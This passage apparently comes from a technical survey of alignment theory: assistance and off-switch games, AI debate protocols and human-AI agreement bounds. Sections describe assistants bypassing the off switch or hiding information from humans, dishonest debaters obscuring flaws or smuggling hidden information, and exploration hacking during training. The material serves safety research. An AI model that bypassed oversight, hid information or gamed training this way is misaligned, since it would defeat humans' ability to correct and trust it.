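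These results don't show how to get two independent players to adopt the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes someone can program both players to follow the plan, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". Laidlaw and colleagues avoided the joint problem in their Minecraft experiments by fixing a model of the human and computing only the assistant's response.

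### Six preferences and two signals

A small game shows why an equilibrium is not enough. The human has one of six equally likely preferences and can send signal A or signal B. The assistant sees the signal and chooses one of three actions. Both players get 1 if the action satisfies the preference and 0 otherwise.

| Assistant's action | Preferences it satisfies |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 2, 5 |
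| Z | 3, 4, 6 |

A human policy assigns a signal to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns an action to each signal, so there are 2^6 × 3^2 = 576 pairs of deterministic policies.

Suppose the assistant answers A with X and B with Y, and the human sends B for preference 5 and A for everything else. These strategies satisfy every preference except 6, so the pair is worth 5/6. The human cannot do better by changing signals, because neither X nor Y satisfies preference 6. The assistant cannot do better by changing answers, because X satisfies four of the five preferences for which the human sends A, and Y satisfies the only one for which the human sends B. The pair is therefore an equilibrium.

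The best joint plan uses Y and Z instead. The human sends B for preferences 1, 2 and 5 and A for 3, 4 and 6. The assistant answers B with Y and A with Z, and the reward is always 1. Both players have to change their strategies to reach this plan from the first equilibrium. If only the assistant changes, by answering A with Z, the expected reward falls from 5/6 to 4/6.

In another equilibrium, the human always sends A and the assistant always chooses X, which is worth 4/6. This doesn't require the players to agree on what the signals mean. The best joint plan is riskier because the two signals could just as well have the opposite meanings. If the human uses one set of meanings and the assistant uses the other, they get 0 every time.

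The players can quickly find some equilibrium of this game by taking turns choosing best responses. Each improvement satisfies at least one more preference, so there can be at most six improvements, and PPAD-hardness is not the obstacle. The hard part is finding a *good* equilibrium. One way is to check every assistant policy, since the human's best response to each is easy to work out. This game has only nine assistant policies, but one with 20 signals and 100 actions would have 10^40.

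### Securing a share of the best plan

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for learning to play repeated assistance games. In each of *T* rounds, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference may change between rounds in any way that does not depend on how the two play. The assistant learns only the reward of the action it took.

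They measure success by *assistance regret*. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, this is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players received).

Ordinary regret compares what a player earned with what it could have earned by changing only its own behaviour. Assistance regret compares what the players earned with what they could have earned together, so a poor equilibrium counts as a failure, at least when α is 1. In 600 rounds of the six-preference game, with each preference coming up 100 times, players in the equilibrium worth 5/6 per round earn 500 and have a regret of 100.

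Their main theorem sets α to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632. The algorithms run in polynomial time, and their assistance regret grows more slowly than *T*. In the long run, the players therefore earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best joint plan would have earned.

The proof reduces the search for a joint plan to maximising a *submodular* function, one with diminishing returns, which efficient methods can do approximately. Since the human's best response is easy to compute, the search only has to cover the assistant's policy. This policy is a set of pairs, each matching one human action with one response. The value of the set for a given preference is the reward of its best pair, because the human would use that pair. Adding a pair never lowers this value, and it helps less when the set is already large. In the six-preference game, adding Y satisfies three more preferences if the assistant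 has no other actions, but only one more if it already has X.

The method allows fractional choices, so the response to a signal can be half Y and half Z. This makes the problem smooth enough for standard learning algorithms. The method then picks a definite response to each signal at random, in proportion to the fractions, and this step causes the loss. Suppose there are *k* signals, and each has a 1/*k* chance of getting a response that satisfies some preference. In the fractional version, this preference counts as fully satisfied because the chances add up to 1. But if the choices are independent, the probability that at least one signal gets such a response is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*. This is 3/4 for two signals and approaches 1 − 1/*e* as *k* grows.

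So far, one planner has chosen for both players. To let them learn separately, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the planner's algorithm and follow the human's part of the plan. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action to learn the best response to it. The assistant has to relearn its responses whenever the human's plan changes, so the human uses a version of the planner's algorithm that changes the plan only about √*T* times. Regret then grows in proportion to *T*^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

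If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to √*T*, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. When the plan changes, the human uses their ordinary actions to send a secret random string that means "new plan", then spells out the assistant's new policy. For a million rounds of the six-preference game, the string would be 40 signals long and the policy would take another four. The probability that the string ever appears by accident is at most one in a million.

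With a regret of *T*^(3/4), cutting the average shortfall per round by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many at √*T*. If we set the unspecified constants in the bounds to 1, a game with two signals and three actions needs about 200 trillion rounds without the code, or about 2 billion with it, to guarantee an average shortfall of at most 0.05 per round. These are worst-case bounds, so the algorithms may learn much faster in practice.

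Reaching 63 per cent of the maximum can also be a weak standard. In the six-preference game, an assistant that ignores the human and always chooses X achieves 67 per cent. The standard is more meaningful in games with many preferences that need different responses, where no single action does well.

### Why an efficient algorithm cannot promise more

A share of 1 − 1/*e*, about 63 per cent, is the most any efficient algorithm can guarantee, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose *k* sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some *k* sets cover every element from collections in which no *k* sets cover noticeably more than 63 per cent of them.

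Any such collection can be turned into an assistance game. The elements become equally likely preferences, the sets become the assistant's actions, and the human gets *k* signals whose only effect is to inform the assistant. An action earns 1 if its set contains the preference. The assistant can respond to *k* signals with at most *k* different actions, so the best joint plan earns exactly the fraction of elements that the best *k* sets cover. The six-preference game is a small example, with three sets and *k* = 2.

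This limit also applies to agents that learn from experience. If two efficient learners reliably did better than 1 − 1/*e*, a computer could simulate them both on randomly drawn preferences and use their policies to solve the coverage problem.

The hard games last one round, have rewards of only 0 and 1, and give both players identical interests, so the difficulty does not come from long-term planning or conflict. But this is a worst-case result, and the games that arise between people and assistants may be easier.

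### Changing preferences and the human's share of the work

The guarantee fails if preferences can depend on past play. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the players earn 1 only when the assistant names the preference correctly. An adversary who has seen all the earlier rounds chooses the next preference. The human and the assistant randomise separately, so in every round at least one preference has no more than an even chance of being named correctly. If preferences 1 and 2 each have a better than even chance, the assistant must answer "1" to one signal and "2" to the other more than half the time. It then answers "3" to either signal less than half the time, so the adversary picks preference 3.

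The players therefore earn at most 1/2 per round on average. In hindsight, a fixed pair of policies that handles the two most common preferences would have earned at least 2/3, so the regret is at least *T*/6, however much computing power the players have. With five preferences and four signals, the same argument rules out even the 1 − 1/*e* (63 per cent) share, which comes to 0.506 per round, just above the 1/2 limit. People do not choose their preferences to defeat an assistant, so the real loss may be smaller. But an assistant's behaviour can change what people want, and the theorem about the 63 per cent share does not cover such cases.

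In the version without a code, the human also has the harder job, though one might expect the assistant to have it. The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. The human has to run the optimisation algorithm, which tracks a number for every pair of human and assistant actions, or 2,000 numbers if the human has 20 signals and the assistant has 100 responses. The human also has to know the reward of every pair under every preference, and follow the resulting policy even when another action looks better at the time. Software could do the arithmetic, but someone would have to give it the full reward function and, after each round, the human's true preference. Providing this information would be difficult, since researchers study assistance games largely because people find it hard to write down what they want.

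Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach the √*T* rate without agreeing on a code. They also leave open what happens when one preference persists through a long task, as in the Minecraft experiments, or when the assistant has private information too.

### Leaving the off switch to a human who makes mistakes

In the off-switch game, the assistant is considering an action worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, but the assistant knows only how likely each value is. The assistant can act at once, for a payoff of *U*; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or defer to the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off.

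A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so deferring is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Without deferring, the best the assistant can do is the larger of E[*U*], the average of *U*, and 0. The advantage of deferring is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

which is never negative. If the action could turn out to be either good or bad, it is strictly positive. Neither player has to solve for an equilibrium, since the human's choice doesn't depend on the assistant's policy, and the assistant only has to compare a few averages.

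Suppose *U* is +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, the same as switching off, while deferring to a rational human is worth 1.2. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Good actions then go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 3 × *e* = 1.2 − 2.4*e*.

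Deferring is the best choice as long as *e* is below 1/2, so in this example the human only has to do better than a coin toss.

The example is unusually favourable because the possible gains and losses balance exactly. In general, let *G* be the probability that the action is good times the gain, and *L* the probability that it is bad times the loss. Deferring is worth *G*(1 − *e*) − *Le*, and is best only when *e* is below min(*G*, *L*)/(*G* + *L*). If the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, *G* is 1.8 and *L* is 0.3, so deferring is best only if the human is wrong less than one time in seven. At 99 per cent, the limit is about 1.5 per cent.

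Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant that is certain about *U* will defer only to a human who never makes mistakes. They do not always regard this as a flaw. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. But the result also means that the incentive to defer weakens as the assistant becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

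The assistant's estimate of *e* matters too. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 1.70, and acting is worth 1.5. But if the assistant believes the error rate is 20 per cent, it values deferring at only 1.38, so it acts without asking.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a quantal response, in which mistakes become rarer as the difference in payoff grows. With precision λ = 1, the human wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 1 in the original example.

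### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch results assume that the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

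| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best joint plan gives 7/4. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers on modern code, and the human still allows the code only on version 2.0. So even with a shared payoff and a perfectly rational human, the best joint plan can involve bypassing the off switch.

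A player who knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. An assistant with no extra information can therefore always defer, and one that knows everything the human knows never needs to. Between these extremes, the best plan can have the assistant defer less when the human is better informed. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the whole version number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking under the best plan, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

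This happens because deferring also conveys information. In the main example, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from its question that the code is modern. New information can make it more valuable to use this signal differently. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send one more message can change the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring.

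Garber and colleagues argue that less deference may be harmful even if it gives the human a higher payoff, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the human cares about. If so, an assistant that bypasses the human to maximise the payoff may be doing something the human would have stopped.

Private information also makes the best plan hard to find. When the human knows everything relevant, solving the game takes only a few sums. When both sides have private information, deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. The human and the assistant each see a random point. Acting earns a reward if their points are connected and a very large penalty if they are the same. To avoid the penalty, the assistant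 must defer on one group of points and the human must approve on a separate group, so the best joint plan gives the best division.

Computing both policies takes polynomial time again if the human ignores what the assistant's question reveals and decides only from their own observation. In the file example, this restriction does not make the joint plan worse, because the human makes the same choices either way.

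In other games, this simpler human can do worse with more information. Suppose the human sees a number from 1 to 3, the assistant sees a letter, A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely. Acting yields 1 if the number is 1, and −4 if it is 3. If the number is 2, acting yields 2 with A and −3 with B. A human who sees the exact number approves only when it is 1, since acting on a 2 loses 1/2 on average, so the expected payoff is 1/3. A human who sees only whether the number is 3 approves when it is 1 or 2. The assistant can then defer to the human when it sees A and switch itself off when it sees B, which raises the expected payoff to 1/2. An assistant that maximises their shared payoff would therefore have a reason to hide the exact number from the human.

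## Debate when the debaters and the judge have limited computing power

Debate is meant to let a person judge answers that are too complicated to check directly. Two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements about a question, and then the human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but it is far too large to solve by linear programming because each strategy is a complete plan for arguing. Debate's guarantees therefore depend on how well the debaters can play with the computing power they have.

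### Optimal play and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory), there is a judge for whom optimal play by the debaters leads to the right answer. A judge working alone can decide only problems in P, and a judge who checks one AI's solution can decide problems in NP.

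Counting primes shows how a debate can help a judge check a claim that would take too much computation to check alone. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each part. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob challenges the second count. Alice splits that range and says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the last count, and after two more splits Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge has checked four sums and tested one number. For a range up to 2^100, the debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

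The general proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be written as a game of polynomial length between two players, Alice and Bob. The answer to the problem is yes exactly when Alice can win however Bob plays, and a polynomial-time check at the end of the game determines whether she has won.

Bob won the prime debate because he knew which half Alice had miscounted, which required him to count the primes himself. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers up to 2^*n*, or about 10^15 steps when *n* is 100 and 10^45 when *n* is 300. They call the PSPACE result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, so a theory of debate should start from what debaters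 can learn.

The judge's workload is a much smaller obstacle. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the problem's length.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time but puts no limit on the dishonest debater's computation. It treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and the task as a list of *T* steps, some of which consult that black box.

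In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice is honest, every challenge fails. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by redoing them all. For a task with a million steps, Bob does roughly a million steps of work and the human judge checks one. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice to lie, because each step is easy to check by itself.

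People don't always agree, so a second protocol allows their answers to vary. Suppose the task is to review studies of caffeine and learning, and one step is to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, perhaps 3/4. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer the debate records, so neither debater can control it. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate, and human raters decide whether he is right.

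The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the result is to them. Let *K* be a number such that changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K*δ. The number of judgements is then proportional to *K*², however long the task is. With *K* = 1, the published constants give about 20 million judgements for one challenge, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this. *K* can be as large as roughly *T*, and the protocol saves human effort only when *K* is well below √*T*.

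Both protocols require a transcript that a person could check in full, given enough time. Alice may find a solution by any means, but she must then write out a checkable argument that it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Bob also has to predict human judgement accurately at every step. Because the verdict depends on that judgement, a mistake that people would make consistently counts as the right answer.

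Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that even when the verdict is correct, Alice can convey information unrelated to the question by shifting her stated probabilities slightly, within the margin that the judge tolerates. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for errors that persist across many rounds. This limits the strategy, but the transcript can still contain hidden information.

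Some tasks may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge. Li, Xun and colleagues write in a later paper that these protocols work if the result would stay the same even with errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers have a special algebraic structure.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

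The debaters can avoid writing out the whole argument by splitting a claim into parts and following one part at a time, as in the prime-counting debate. But Bob then has to know which part is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The paper had no fix for this difficulty, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

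Suppose *N* is the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each, and Alice claims that *N* is prime. In each round, she splits the remaining possible factors into two halves and says that neither half contains a factor of *N*. Both debaters can quickly find out that *N* is not prime by running the Miller–Rabin test, so they know that one of her statements is false. To identify which one, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses which half to challenge in each round, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10^308.

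When Bob finds no flaw in Alice's argument, the judge can't simply rule for her or against her, because she could make exactly the same argument if *N* really were prime, and Bob would be just as unable to find a flaw. Since no challenge that Bob can find does noticeably better than guessing, lying can be an equilibrium when the debaters have limited time, even though it isn't one when they have unlimited time.

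### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, changes Bob's job from finding the flaw to just estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show where his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
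2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities implies an answer to the main claim.
4. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. If Bob gave the main claim 20 per cent and his new estimates imply 60 per cent, an Alice who said "too low" gains 0.4 on average, multiplied by a factor that grows each round.
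5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This implies his earlier statement that the main claim is false. Whichever true subclaim Alice chooses, his probability for it is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 1 point, so she can gain almost nothing.

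However, a dishonest Bob could give the same ten probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. He would be completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the main answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. An argument whose ten steps must all be right has ρ = 10. If a claim depends on what a majority of studies find and two-thirds support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

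Let *d* be the number of times the debate splits a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, even one with unstable arguments, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. A true claim with no stable argument may be rejected, but Alice doesn't gain by lying.

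The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses a best response. At any approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers wrongly less than 5ε of the time, provided neither debater can gain as much as ε/ρ^(*d*+1) by deviating. With ρ = 4, five splits (*d* = 5) and a target error rate of 5 per cent (ε = 0.01), any gain from deviating must be below about 0.0000024, on payoffs that run from roughly −1 to 1. In this example, Alice must also have stable arguments that she can fully answer for all but about one question in 400,000.

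Bob's computation is polynomial in the length of the question, but the bound on it grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. With *q* = 10 and the numbers above, the bound is a circuit of more than 10^22 gates, ignoring an unspecified constant, and each gate may query Alice's strategy. A much smaller circuit might be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that.

The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not how to find him. It improves his estimates step by step until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth, but each step uses the true answers, which the debaters don't have, so the procedure "cannot be run", in the paper's words. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the verdict on any particular question can be wrong. The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers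 who later joined as authors found and corrected.

### Replacing the estimator with a fixed rule

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob uses a linear program to calculate how sensitive the main claim is to errors in those answers. If this sensitivity, which is the same quantity as ρ, exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the linear program.

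For example, suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so Bob finds one at least a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single false one is enough to change the result. Bob's chance of picking it could then be as low as 1 in 50, and the rules make Alice lose for relying on such a fragile argument.

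Each split preserves a lie with probability at least 1/ρ, so after *d* splits Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five splits, this is 1 in 1,024, and Bob would need about 4,700 repeated debates to catch the false answer with 99 per cent probability. If each of the five splits had 99 parts, checking the entire argument would require judging more than 9 billion claims.

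Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, predict Alice or respond to her strategy. Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other debater does, and the guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. As before, Alice must have a stable argument and be able to answer all its parts.

Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose every split has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different. To be right 99 per cent of the time, Bob and the judge together must then consult human judgement, or an accurate prediction of it, at least 0.98 × ρ^*d* times, which is about 1,000 times in the example. If every part of an argument must be true, ρ equals the number of parts per split and ρ^*d* is the number of final questions in the argument, so debate has almost no advantage over checking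 everything. Long mathematical proofs have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a proof checker such as Lean.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

These theorems describe debaters who already play well. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would find approximate equilibria, as it seemed to in Go, though they knew of no theory that explained why it should. They also wrote that self-play might fail if both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Check-or-trust has a similar cycle.

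"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing six pixels to a judge. This raised the judge's accuracy from 59 to 89 per cent. The game was small enough for the programs to choose their moves by searching ahead, so they needed no training, and the experiment did not test whether training can find good strategies.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that training converges. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, here an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The sketch's first main claim is that training has reached an approximate *global* equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. Rewards that have stopped rising are evidence of a *local* equilibrium, where small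 changes don't help. Buhl and colleagues offer only what they call weak evidence that the equilibrium is also global: algorithms can quickly find Stackelberg equilibria in games that, unlike debate, are written out as tables.

They worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument, and the rewards would level off as if none existed. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob to see whether her reward falls. But the test would not reveal a counterargument that Bob still refuses to try, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

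For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to a best response. They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has worked. That payoff is informative only if Bob is close to a best response, because a dishonest Alice can also earn a high payoff against a weak Bob.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found this improvement on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Buhl and colleagues note that such gains had not carried over to debates where the judge has the same information as the debaters, which is closer to the case where an AI's advantage over a person is better reasoning. Researchers have also tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate, using difficult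 multiple-choice questions with known answers, but the training failed. They blamed a mismatch between the theorem's assumptions and gradient-based learning, as well as the small scale of the test.

Self-play will probably produce debaters that similar debaters find hard to beat. But nothing in the theory or the experiments suggests that it will bring them within a few millionths of a global equilibrium, as the prover-estimator theorem requires in the example above. Even for a game with only a million strategies, the regret bound for Hedge guarantees that closeness only after trillions of rounds.

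The protocol of Li and colleagues is easier to train because Bob can be an ordinary program that follows the sampling rule. Alice then only has to learn a best response to a known opponent, so the two debaters can't keep adapting to each other without settling. But in the example with five splits, Alice may lose only one debate in 1,024 when she lies, which gives her very little reason to stop if her reward depends on a single debate. Rewarding her only if she wins all of 4,700 debates would fix the incentive, but it would require 4,700 times as many debates. She would still have to discover honest, stable arguments during training, and exploration hacking could prevent that too.

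## How many messages a human and an AI need to agree

Debate requires AI systems that argue against each other nearly as well as possible. In an agreement protocol, a human and an AI only have to exchange estimates by a fixed procedure until the estimates match. The resources required are the number of messages and the computation needed for each one.

### Agreement with a common prior

Suppose two Bayesians start with the same prior over all possible states of the world, and each updates it on private evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that they cannot "agree to disagree": if each knows the other's estimate of some quantity, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two estimates must be equal.

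Suppose a plan's risk score is 2/3 if the AI's test finds a fault, plus 1/3 if the human's test finds one. The tests are independent, and each finds a fault half the time. Each side sees only its own result. The AI has found a fault, so it reports an expected score of 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The human works out from this number what the AI found. The human's test found nothing, so the human replies 2/3. The AI can now infer the human's result and also moves to 2/3, so they agree after two messages without describing their evidence.

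The exchange can take longer when there is more evidence, but Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that its length has a limit that does not depend on the number of possible states. If the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1, the two estimates come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 messages.

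The proof uses the average, over all states, of the squared estimate. After hearing the AI's estimate, the human knows everything it conveys and possibly more. The average squared estimate therefore rises from the AI's report to the human's reply by exactly the average squared difference between them. In the example, it rises from 0.361 to 0.389, an increase of (1/6)², because the reply always differs from the report by 1/6. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

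Each message can also be as short as "high", "medium" or "low", describing the sender's estimate relative to that of an imaginary observer who hears only the conversation. The number of messages needed to agree stays of the same order.

If one Bayesian puts the chance of an event at 90 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent, the first should expect the second's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Real arguments do not work this way, since few people enter one expecting to be so persuasive.

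### What it costs to compute the messages

To interpret a report, the human has to consider what the AI would have reported in every possible state. After a few messages, this depends on what the AI would have inferred from the human's earlier replies, and so on. Aaronson lets computationally limited agents evaluate the quantity in any given state and sample states that either of them would consider possible. Before the conversation, each agent builds a tree of samples with one level per message. The agents also add a little random noise to their messages, because otherwise a tiny error in an estimate near a threshold could change the message completely.

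The number of samples and evaluations does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for ε = δ = 1/2, the bound exceeds 2^36,864, or about 10^11,000. It is this large partly because an observer with unlimited computing power must be almost unable to tell the transcript from a conversation between perfect Bayesians. Aaronson expected better methods to need fewer samples and evaluations, and concluded that complexity is not the main barrier to agreement. He instead blamed the assumption of a common prior, which he considered a poor idealisation of how people come to disagree.

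### Many objectives and no common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption that agents share a common prior. Its model has *N* agents, at least one of them human, and *M* objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of up to *D* states. The agents reach ⟨*M*, *N*, ε, δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective, all their expected values lie within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi counts assistance games as a special case with one objective and a shared prior.

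The main theorem states that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power reach agreement after a number of messages of order

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

The published bound is the same as in Nayebi's 2025 preprint. The term with *D* covers the messages the agents need before their beliefs are consistent with some common prior. Each informative message rules out states for at least one agent, so the finite number of states limits how many such messages there can be. Once their beliefs are consistent with a common prior, the agents follow Aaronson's procedure, which accounts for the remaining messages.

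With one objective, two agents and ε = δ = 0.1, the agents need 10,000 messages plus a number proportional to *D*, ignoring constant factors. (Aaronson's theorem has δ in the denominator where Nayebi's has δ², which would reduce the 10,000 to 1,000.) If a state records whether the AI cut corners at each of thirty steps, *D* is 2^30, or about a billion, and the 10,000 is negligible. At one message per second, the conversation would take about 34 years.

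However, the agents spend most of that time exchanging estimates instead of evidence. Thirty bits can identify any one of 2^30 states, so two agents could tell each other everything they know about the state in 60 bits. Any remaining disagreement would come from their priors alone.

The theorem also has a gap, because its proof assumes that while two agents disagree, some message will eventually rule out a state for one of them. Suppose a human and an AI have seen the same test results, but because of their priors, one puts the chance that a plan is safe at 90 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. Neither has private evidence, so each would report the same number in every state they consider possible, and neither would learn anything about the plan from the other's reports. They could repeat these numbers forever. The bound therefore holds only if the messages keep providing new information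 until a common prior fits both sides' beliefs.

### How few messages could be enough

Nayebi also proves lower bounds. In the most general one, there are objectives for which every protocol needs on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits. For one objective, two agents and ε = 0.1, this is only a few bits, far below the upper bound.

In the preprint's proof, each agent holds a private number and the objective depends on the sum of these numbers. The proof counts about log(1/ε) bits for every pair of agents, so the number of bits grows as *N*². But the agents could all send their rounded numbers to one agent, who sends back the sum, and the number of bits would then grow roughly as *N* log *N*. The growth with *M* is better supported, because each objective in the example depends on separate numbers, so learning about one objective gives no information about the others.

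Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that designers should choose a small set of objectives. This follows if human values consist of an exponentially large number of unrelated objectives. If many of a person's preferences can be predicted from a few others, the lower bound supports this conclusion much less strongly.

The published version adds stronger bounds for restricted protocols. In one such protocol, the probability of sending a given bit can differ between states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first reconcile their priors through a particular set of equations. They then need at least on the order of *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures the distance between the priors. With 2^30 states and ν = 0.1, *D*ν is about 100 million. The limit on probabilities excludes the 60-bit shortcut, because naming a state rules out all the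 others.

### Limited computation and reward hacking

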